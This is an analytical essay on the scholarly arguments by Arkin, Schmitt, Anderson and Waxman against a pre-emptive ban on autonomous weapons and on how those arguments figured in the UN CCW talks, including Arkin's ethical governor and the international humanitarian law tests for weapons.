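# The scholarly case against banning autonomous weapons and its role in the UN talks

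## The proposed ban, the Geneva talks and the scholars who opposed it

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2012 human rights campaigners began pressing for a treaty to ban them before armies came to rely on them. Since 2014 states have debated a ban in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Four American scholars made the best-known case against a ban. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. The lawyer Michael Schmitt held that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, also lawyers, thought that gradual regulation would work better than prohibition.

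### What the ban would cover

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines such a system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself onto a tank is semi-autonomous if the gunner picked the tank. The South African jurist Christof Heyns noted in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), written for the UN Human Rights Council, that Human Rights Watch, the advocacy group behind the call for a ban, endorsed the same definition. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, it kept the definition but dropped the word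 "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a further update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Taken literally, the definition covers weapons already in service. The Pentagon's glossary expressly includes human-supervised systems among autonomous weapons. An operator watches such a system and can break off an engagement, but the weapon does not need approval to attack. Heyns wrote that the Phalanx system on American Aegis cruisers automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft. The ground-based Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, also has autonomous functions. After launch, Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars and destroys them on its own. According to ICRC (2014), the summary of an expert meeting that the International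 Committee of the Red Cross held that March, armed forces use such weapons narrowly. The weapons mostly defend rather than attack, target vehicles and objects more than people, and operate at sea or in other simple surroundings.

Directive 3000.09 banned no class of weapon outright. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that American diplomats later repeated in Geneva. Commanders may use supervised systems to protect manned bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided the weapon does not select humans as targets. They may also use autonomous systems for non-lethal purposes such as jamming equipment. Any other autonomous weapon needs the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before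 it reaches the troops. The directive still covers a supervised weapon that defends a manned installation, and exempts it only from this extra senior approval. A trade-journal notice, *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), therefore incorrectly placed Patriot outside the directive.

The campaigners meant a different kind of machine. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes "fully autonomous weapons" as something that does not yet exist. Heyns added that where a robot decides in nanoseconds, the person with the power to override it is in practice out of the loop. France reserved the term for systems with no link at all to the chain of command, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), a participant's account of the Geneva talks. Most delegations agreed that the weapons under discussion did not exist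 yet. People could therefore accept the Pentagon's sentence word for word and still disagree about whether a treaty would deprive a cruiser of its last line of defence. A ban looks reckless under a wide definition but seems to forbid hardly anything an army would want under one as narrow as France's.

### The rules of war at issue

Much of the dispute is about whether a machine could follow international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a soldier may fire on an enemy rifleman but not on a farmer. Heyns gave a harder case, in which a robot must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. He also doubted that a robot could recognise when a soldier was wounded or surrendering.

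Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot even if the blast could damage a nearby house, but may not flatten an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. There is no formula for comparing harm with advantage, and Heyns pointed out that a target's value changes over the course of a conflict. The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as striking a factory at night after the workers have gone home.

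These three rules concern how a force uses a weapon. Lawyers call a weapon unlawful per se when it is unlawful whatever the target. Poison gas is the standard example, but a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a prisoner with it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that wants a new weapon to determine first whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. The United States never joined the protocol, but Heyns noted that it had set up formal weapons reviews as early as 1947.

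Finally, the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Someone who objected to blinding lasers before any treaty mentioned them could have appealed to it. The extent to which it is legally binding is disputed.

### The campaign and its opponents

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the first government policy on the subject, came out two days later. In the spring of 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition whose single demand was a pre-emptive ban, meaning one adopted before the weapons are in use.

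Arkin, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology and one of the four scholars, had worked on the subject for years by then. He published his main text, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in 2009, after research that the US Army had funded. In it he proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that blocks a robot's use of force unless the attack satisfies coded legal and ethical constraints.

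Schmitt headed the international law department at the US Naval War College and had earlier spent twenty years in the US Air Force, much of it as a military lawyer. In his main text, "Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics" (February 2013), he was responding chiefly to *Losing Humanity*.

Anderson, a law professor at American University in Washington, had once directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, the organisation he was now arguing against. Waxman teaches law at Columbia University and served in the George W. Bush administration. Their essay "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers" appeared in the journal *Policy Review* in 2012, and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published a longer version in 2013.

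### The Heyns report

Heyns's report, dated 9 April 2013, was the first UN document to weigh both camps' arguments at length. Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the Human Rights Council as Special Rapporteur, asked for less than the campaigners did. He wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the "testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of these weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. A panel of experts would meanwhile work out what the framework should contain. Heyns accepted that autonomous weapons might comply with IHL in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, but he put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy them. He also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. If it is, he wrote, technical competence cannot justify the weapons.

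Heyns cited all four scholars, though some much more than others. He cited Arkin in six footnotes and named him once in the main text, for the ethical governor. In the remaining notes, he cited Arkin on definitions, why armies want autonomy, the likelihood that robots would work in teams with soldiers, and the idea of assigning responsibility before a robot goes into action. Heyns also listed him with Anderson and Waxman as writers who believe the technology could make war more humane.

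Two further notes cite Anderson and Waxman. One concerns the overlap between military and civilian robotics, which makes the technology hard to regulate. The other is attached to an objection that Heyns rejected. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that a state will go to war more readily if it risks no soldiers. The objection is that this reasoning would make smart bombs and high-altitude airstrikes equally suspect, because they also protect the attacker's soldiers. Heyns replied that reducing the risk to one's own side is fundamentally different from removing it. He doubted that "war" was still the right word when one side could lose only money.

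Heyns cited Schmitt once, with a "see in response" in the footnote on *Losing Humanity*, and did not discuss his argument. Heyns's remark that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and do not rape, sounds much like Arkin, but it has no footnote, and by 2013 the idea was common enough that he could have got it from several people.

### How the issue reached the CCW

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and twenty states responded. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), several of them, including France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan, said that the subject belonged in the CCW. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her account is partisan, but it is the fullest record of these early meetings.

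The choice of forum mattered a great deal because the CCW's parties decide by consensus. They regulate particular weapons through protocols added to the framework treaty. Campaigners especially liked the precedent of Protocol IV, which pre-emptively outlawed blinding lasers in 1995. But in 1996 the parties managed only a weak protocol on landmines, and Canada then led willing states outside the CCW to conclude the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to act on them in 2006. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* reports that campaigners suspected some governments of favouring the CCW because consensus let them slow progress. It also describes advocates of a ban as trying to move the subject to friendlier bodies, such as the Human Rights Council.

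On 15 November 2013 the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal Meeting of Experts the following May to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Any party could have blocked the meeting. The mandate committed them to very little, since they would not negotiate anything there and the chair would report on the meeting under his own responsibility.

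### The Meetings of Experts

Governments prepared in smaller meetings. On 6 and 7 February 2014 the US Naval War College, where Schmitt worked, held a workshop on the legal implications of autonomous weapons for representatives of the American, Australian, Canadian, Israeli and British armed forces. Wareham lists the militaries that attended but does not name the speakers, so the workshop shows only that military officials were discussing the law at Schmitt's institution.

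The Red Cross meeting of 26 to 28 March was broader, with 21 states and 13 independent experts, including Arkin, who gave a presentation. It was held under the Chatham House Rule, which bars anyone from attributing remarks to a speaker. The suggestion that there may be a duty to develop technology that could reduce the harm of war to civilians is therefore attributed only to "some" in the published summary. This is close to Arkin's position, but it is impossible to tell from the summary whether states heard it from him.

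Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first CCW Meeting of Experts, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Wareham reports that the CCW's support staff counted 87 participating states and called it a record for such a meeting, though elsewhere she gives the number as 86. Five states called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* reported that American officials considered talk of a ban or any other specific measure "premature". Nobody argued vigorously for the weapons, and by Wareham's account only Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of them as desirable.

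Two of the four scholars were among the eighteen outside experts who opened the sessions. Arkin debated the pros and cons of the weapons with Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics in favour of a ban. Waxman sat on the first legal panel. *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, a collection kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists his subject as the implementation of Article 36 and the law on the conduct of war. Schmitt and Anderson are not on the programme. Speakers on the other side included the philosopher Peter Asaro, a member of Sharkey's committee, who addressed the session on ethics, and Heyns, who spoke on law. The campaign also brought forty delegates, who ran daily side events and asked questions from the floor.

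The parties held two more informal meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance rose to 90 and then 94 states, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), and the number of invited experts rose to 30 and then 34. By the end of the third meeting, fourteen states supported a ban. That meeting also recommended a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 without producing a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban and settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes this wording as having no clear content and no settled legal status.

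## Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than soldiers

Arkin had a low opinion of how people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), a paper drawn mostly from his book, he wrote that he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical on the battlefield, but was convinced that they could behave more ethically than soldiers. A robot therefore passes his test if it breaks the law less often than the troops it replaces would have in the same place, even if it still kills some people it should not.

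### The argument

The argument runs in five steps:

1. Soldiers abuse and kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, and training does not reliably stop them.
2. A robot has no such emotions and need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it.
3. It can also combine data from more sensors and other sources than a person can, and do so faster.
4. Robots could therefore come to violate IHL less often than soldiers do.
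5. Fewer violations mean fewer dead civilians, so a ban on such robots would cost lives.

In his 2010 paper, Arkin did not discuss a ban. He claimed only that robots of this kind could save civilians and that the research was "worth pursuing vigorously". But anyone who accepts the first four steps of the argument will find the fifth hard to reject, which made it useful to people who opposed a treaty for other reasons.

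Arkin's argument depends largely on the fact that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a frightened family, and he may die if he wrongly holds his fire. A commander can let a robot wait because its loss is acceptable.

A remotely piloted drone has the same advantage, however, because its pilot is not in danger either. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the full report of the March 2014 Red Cross meeting, records the objection that remotely operated weapons under direct human control could deliver many of the supposed benefits of autonomy. Arkin partly answers this objection in his 2010 paper, where he cited press reports that faulted American drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan and worried that distance numbs people to killing. His case for autonomy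 over remote control therefore rests on the failings of human operators.

Some of those failings involve no malice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin blamed this partly on "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He wrote that engineers could build robots without that weakness. He also thought that robots working alongside soldiers could report the violations they observed and might deter some just by being there, though unarmed robots could do the same.

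### The evidence on soldiers

Arkin's main evidence on human conduct is a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The survey team worked in August and September 2006, and for the first time in this series of surveys it asked about battlefield ethics. Arkin reproduced twelve of its findings, including these:

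| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels, and violations were also more common among those who had lost a member of their team. This fits Arkin's view that emotion drives abuse.

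The survey is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood 2007), an article from the military's own news service, defines mistreatment as stealing from a noncombatant, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. These are abuses, but none is a decision to shoot, so the figures don't provide a rate of unlawful killing that a robot would have to beat. Most of the other answers concern attitudes. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited leadership and training. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated people or property, though she was right that approving of torture is different from torturing.

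The armed forces also drew a different lesson from the survey than Arkin did. According to Wood, the Army added more battlefield ethics to its courses for junior leaders. Arkin concluded that it "seems unrealistic" to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. The survey cannot show which lesson was right, because it did not compare troops before and after better training.

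Some of Arkin's other evidence counts against his conclusion. He cited S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 claim, which historians have since disputed, that only 15% of a group of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Arkin used this to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. But if the claim is even roughly true, many soldiers have a reluctance to kill that a robot would not have.

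### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the ethical governor and demonstrated it in simulation in 2009. The robot's main software proposes an action, and the governor either passes it on to the weapons or blocks it. The governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

The governor receives the proposed action and a description of the surroundings. For each possible target, the robot's perception software supplies a category, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number for how certain that classification is. The design also allows for intelligence from a wider military network.

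The governor compares this information with a set of constraints, which programmers write as logical statements and label as prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions taken from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. A short-term store holds the rules of engagement for the mission. One prohibition in the prototype forbids the robot to attack a target it has identified if the target is close to a cultural landmark. An obligation might require the robot to engage enemy convoys.

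Before the governor considers any attack, a human must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. Let λ be the robot's certainty about the target and τ the minimum certainty, which the operators set before the mission. The robot may fire only if:

- λ is at least τ;
- no prohibition applies;
- at least one obligation applies;
- the expected collateral damage is acceptable for that target.

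A single prohibition stops an attack, however many obligations favour it. Arkin later explained in UNODA (2017), a collection of papers from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, that an attack that isn't prohibited still requires an obligation from a human commander. In this respect the governor is stricter than IHL, which lets a soldier attack a lawful target without a specific duty to do so.

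To limit collateral damage, the software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon could destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. It estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties for each position, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then looks up the limit on collateral damage in a table, based on the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. The table allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the best position exceeds the limit, the software tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon meets the limit, the robot does not fire.

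In one simulated mission, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs finds an enemy convoy inside its assigned kill zone, near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The main software proposes an attack. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor moves on to the choice of weapon and position. It rejects a release point from which a bomb would damage the hospital, and it must also avoid damaging the apartment building. It then finds a point that spares both buildings, and the drone may bomb the convoy from there, although the people in the taxi may die. In another simulation, the drone finds enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

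The simulations tested whether the software would apply its rules correctly when given accurate information about a situation. In the convoy case, the drone's software already had the information that the vehicles belonged to the enemy and that the nearby building was a hospital. Arkin's team stated its assumption that robots would one day identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle, and the 2010 paper lists this among the "daunting problems" that remained. The researchers also made up the weapons data and the table of acceptable damage for the demonstration. No soldiers took part, so the simulations could not show that a robot would behave better than a soldier.

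### The debate with Sharkey

Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated on 13 May 2014, the first day of the first Meeting of Experts. Siegel (2014), in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, wrote that the UN had distributed articles on the dispute to delegates beforehand.

Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" and urged research into ethical military robots. Wareham reports that Arkin considered a ban premature but opposed deploying the weapons unless they could comply with IHL. He supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and determined whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. This put him closer to Heyns than to most opponents of a ban. But Heyns also wanted to halt testing, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish the benefits without testing.

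Sharkey's first objection was that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a fully autonomous weapon to distinguish lawful targets from civilians. The governor depends on such a method. The view at the Red Cross meeting had been similarly pessimistic. According to the ICRC, software that could make the judgements IHL requires was impossible with the technology of the time and unlikely in the foreseeable future. Both assessments are now more than twelve years old, and machine vision has improved greatly since. The objection was sound for the robots of 2014, but Arkin had never claimed that they were ready.

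His argument about proportionality has held up better. Sharkey said that weighing military advantage against civilian lives takes the judgement of an experienced commander, because there is no quantitative way to do it. The governor seems to make this judgement only because people have already rated the target's military necessity and set out in a table how much damage each rating justifies. The software then finds the least destructive option within that limit. That would be useful, but whoever fills in the table still makes the hard judgement, and if an officer rates a target 5, the table sets no limit on the damage.

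Sharkey also warned that nobody could predict how autonomous weapons would behave in unanticipated circumstances against an enemy who adapts, or what would happen when different countries' machines met. He thought Arkin was imagining a single nation using the weapons in limited circumstances, whereas the likely outcome was heavy investment and mass proliferation. This is a serious difficulty for the fifth step of the argument. Robots with a working governor might save civilians, but the governor is an add-on between the robot's main software and its weapons, and a buyer who finds it inconvenient can leave it out. For the weapons to save lives overall, careful armies would then have to save more people with them than careless or vicious armies killed.

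After the two men had spoken, Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She added that handing robots decisions over life and death was not inevitable, even if robots themselves might be. A Chinese delegate, speaking in a personal capacity, was troubled by the effort to design even deadlier weapons.

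The next day the Geneva law professor Marco Sassòli told delegates that a computer would not commit crimes such as rape. Heather Roff, an American scholar of the ethics of war, replied that rape in war is often state policy. Her point also applies to the killing of civilians. Arkin listed a dozen reasons why people kill civilians in war. Some are passions such as revenge, but others are plans to punish a population, gain a strategic advantage, or remove people who might fight later. He wrote that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but commanders who think that way could still order a machine to kill. Arkin's robots might help prevent massacres that soldiers commit in a rage, but when a government orders the massacre, an obedient robot could be worse than a soldier, who may refuse.

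### Arkin's later position

Arkin returned to the subject in the UNODA collection, published in November 2017, the month of the GGE's first session. He repeated, in almost the same words, his six reasons for thinking robots could outperform soldiers, but no longer cited the Army survey. He added examples of ethical software from other laboratories, such as a system that keeps underwater vehicles out of forbidden areas. His own group had adapted the governor for a small robot that steps in when relations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver deteriorate. He wrote that use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". The chapter does not mention a ban or a moratorium.

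Arkin evidently still thought a pause was compatible with his account of human failings. In 2019 he joined six other researchers, including the ban supporters Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, in writing a roadmap that proposed a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons aimed at people, with possible exceptions. The roadmap also called for research into technology that could reduce harm to civilians.

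Karolina Zawieska, a Polish researcher who wrote the chapter after Arkin's in the UNODA collection, rejected his framing of the problem. She objected to his premise that armies will inevitably deploy autonomous robots, because states have not yet made that choice. She also doubted that designers would have much practical reason to limit a weapon's lethality when the main aim of military research is tactical superiority. She feared that if the machines did reduce suffering, the people who start wars would find war more acceptable.

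### How far states took up the argument

The clearest echo of Arkin's argument in a state's position came from the United States, the day after its delegation heard him debate. In the session on ethics, the Americans asked other governments how the ethical calculation changes if a weapon can reduce civilian casualties. Wareham calls this "Arkin's question", but her summary doesn't make clear whether the Americans named him or her note-takers made the connection.

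Arkin's influence on Israel is less certain. On 15 May the Israeli delegation argued that autonomous weapons might comply better with IHL because they would be more predictable and "unemotional". This resembles Arkin's argument, but by then the delegates had also heard the lawyers Nils Melzer and Matthew Waxman say that machines could avoid wrongs or mistakes that come from human emotion. Israel could have taken the idea from any of them or held it before the meeting. Its claim about predictability also contradicts what Sharkey had told the meeting two days earlier.

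*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the GGE's April session, is the fullest official statement of the humanitarian case. It names none of the four scholars. The United States argues that existing weapons with computers and autonomous functions have already reduced the risk to civilians, and that further development could reduce it more. In one of the paper's examples, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years with hundreds of bombs before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Other examples include mines that deactivate themselves, software that predicts blast damage, and a guided bomb of about 200 pounds with a small warhead. These are a reasonable answer to Williams's question, since armies do sometimes build weapons to limit unintended harm. The paper attributes this to self-interest as well as law,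 because indiscriminate force wastes resources.

Most of these examples involve precision more than the kind of autonomy under debate. The paper comes closest to Arkin's point about self-protection in a passage on self-defence. Troops under fire have little time for precautions, and robots can reduce the number of people exposed, which allows a force to exercise "tactical patience". But the paper's examples are remotely piloted aircraft and scouting robots.

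The US submission does not suggest that robots would be more ethical than soldiers. It describes commanders who mistake civilians for combatants as acting "in good faith", and it does not mention anger, revenge or the 2006 survey. It would have been strange for a government to present evidence of its own troops' misconduct at a UN meeting. Still, the United States reached the policy conclusion that Arkin's argument supports, that states should encourage innovation in this area instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. It did not rely on his premise about soldiers or adopt his call for a moratorium.

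### Whether human and machine conduct can be compared

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, made a new case in 2023 that robots could behave better than soldiers. He relied more on psychology than on atrocities, arguing that bias, stress and fatigue distort soldiers' decisions in ways that training can hardly correct. The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic, both members of the committee that Sharkey chaired in 2014, wrote a reply, and Heller answered them in 2025.

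Schwarz and Renic called a side-by-side comparison of soldiers and machines "not productive". They objected partly on moral grounds, arguing that killing has a meaning for human beings that no machine can grasp and that a count of errors leaves out. They also objected that Heller had compared real soldiers with an imaginary machine. Some of his evidence for machine vision came from companies. A claim of nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons, for example, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They considered the belief that machines will outperform soldiers morally "an article of faith". Their own view that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings already looks dated, but results from a shopping mall are still weak evidence of how a system would perform in battle.

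Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that his position was a prediction, which events could prove wrong. He would permit an autonomous weapon only where it complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and he put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thought machines might meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. He also asked his critics whether they would still object if a machine demonstrably killed fewer civilians. If they would, they are accepting extra deaths for the sake of a principle, and if not, they disagree with him only about the facts. Heller is right that Schwarz and Renic need to answer this question, which they never quite do.

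Marta Bo, another lawyer who replied to Heller, pointed out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, a gap the 2006 survey also left. Heller answered that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that there are figures for how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither the studies nor the figures measure how often soldiers choose the wrong target in battle.

Public evidence from the field does not show whether autonomous weapons would behave better than soldiers. Heller cited a 2024 press report about a Ukrainian quadcopter that locked onto a man and followed him without a pilot. The Pentagon would call even this drone semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. Schwarz and Renic cited Project Maven, an American system that uses AI to propose targets, whose operators could approve as many as 80 an hour. In 2018 the United States had presented the same project's video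 analysis as a way to make commanders more aware of civilians. Neither example includes a count of civilians hit or spared to compare with the record of soldiers in similar fighting. Armed forces are best placed to collect such figures, but states need not publish their weapons reviews, so a government could decide that it had met Heller's burden of proof without showing anyone else the evidence.

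## Michael Schmitt's claim that existing law does not forbid autonomous weapons

Schmitt (2013) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful, because an army can use it where there are no civilians. This argument does not depend on robots behaving better than soldiers. He thought Human Rights Watch had missed this point in *Losing Humanity* because it confused weapons that are unlawful per se with unlawful uses of lawful weapons.

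Schmitt also found the demand for a ban odd, because if autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards that Human Rights Watch listed, they would already be unlawful under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### When the weapon itself is unlawful

A hypothetical drone illustrates how Schmitt's rules fit together. It recognises tanks but not civilians, and it destroys any enemy tank it finds within an area its operators have set. Schmitt did not use this exact example, but one of his own was an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert.

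The law forbids weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose. Schmitt noted that this rule concerns a weapon's effect on the person it hits, not how it locates that person. An autonomous aircraft would break the rule if it dropped bombs whose fragments surgeons could not easily locate, but only because of the bombs. The same aircraft would comply if it carried an ordinary anti-tank warhead.

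The law also forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. Schmitt compared autonomous weapons to the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired at cities during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Those attacks were unlawful because the missile could not reliably hit the military targets inside the cities. But Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in the open desert, so the Scud was not unlawful per se. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon fails this test only if it cannot be discriminate in any circumstances within its intended use. The drone passes because it could attack tanks in an empty desert.

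Schmitt wrote that a weapon designed to attack people in towns must be able to tell fighters from civilians, and is otherwise unlawful per se. A weapon without that ability must have a limit on its range or operating time that keeps it away from inhabited areas. The drone therefore passes this test as a desert weapon if it has such a limit. It is less clear whether a state could lawfully buy it for street fighting, since it would attack only tanks but could not detect the people beside them.

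Finally, a weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot control its effects. Schmitt's examples were a contagious disease and malicious software that spreads from a military network into a civilian one. The drone's warhead explodes where it hits, so the drone passes this test too.

States apply these tests in a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Schmitt held that customary law requires even states outside the protocol, such as the United States, to review a new weapon before they use it, and that any significant modification requires a new review. Reviewers consider only the weapon's intended use in the abstract, so they normally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. Schmitt doubted that reviews would restrict autonomous weapons as a class.

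### When the use is unlawful

The drone raises few problems in the empty desert, although a tank crew trying to surrender would be one even there. Its operator has much more to worry about in a city.

The rule of distinction requires an attacker to hold fire when doubt about a target would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt thought that software could in theory estimate how likely a person is to be a lawful target. It would lower the estimate if its sensors detected a child and raise it if the person fired a weapon. He found it harder to say where operators should set the threshold for attacking, because an attacker may accept more doubt in the thick of battle than in a quiet district. If a drone sometimes mistakes a bus for a tank, an operator who sends it into heavy traffic may well be making an indiscriminate attack.

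A drone that always identified its targets correctly would still fire at a tank parked beside a crowded café, which raises the question of proportionality. Schmitt thought a machine could estimate the expected civilian harm about as well as armies already do. Armies use a procedure that accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Military advantage is harder to assess. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front, and Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to make such judgements robustly any time soon.

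His solution was for people to decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable when attacking a tank, set the limit very low, and adjust it as the campaign develops. The software could then raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or change it depending on whether a tank was heading towards the front. This is much like the table in Arkin's ethical governor, where a person also makes the hard judgement beforehand. The drone could not apply even this rule because it cannot count the people nearby, so its operator would have to know from other sources that the streets were clear.

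Schmitt complained that *Losing Humanity* ignored precautions in attack, which he considered the key to the controversy. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, for example by sending a surveillance aircraft ahead. They must also choose the weapon likely to harm the fewest civilians if this costs them no military advantage. Sending the drone would be unlawful if soldiers with a guided missile could destroy the tank just as surely, with less danger to civilians and no significant risk to themselves. But sometimes the autonomous weapon might be the least harmful option, and a ban would then leave the army free to use a more harmful one. Schmitt admitted that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity", since it depends on what is feasible. Outsiders would find it hard to contradict an army that claimed it had no better weapon available.

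Schmitt set out the concessions more plainly in *Out of the Loop* (2013), written with Jeffrey Thurnher, an army officer who taught in his department. They wrote that some autonomous weapons would already be unlawful per se and that the law would severely limit the use of others. Their remaining claim, that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, is modest and hard to fault as a reading of the treaty rules.

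### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Human Rights Watch had argued that there is no fair and effective way to hold anyone responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Schmitt replied that people still program the weapon and decide to use it. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack if he sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix. A commander is also guilty if he ordered the attack, or if he knew it was coming and did nothing to stop it.

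All these people have done something plainly wrong. It is harder to say who should be held responsible when an army has tested a weapon properly and an operator uses it as intended, but it kills civilians anyway. The United States said in its 2017 working paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the GGE's first session, that mere accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if civilians die.

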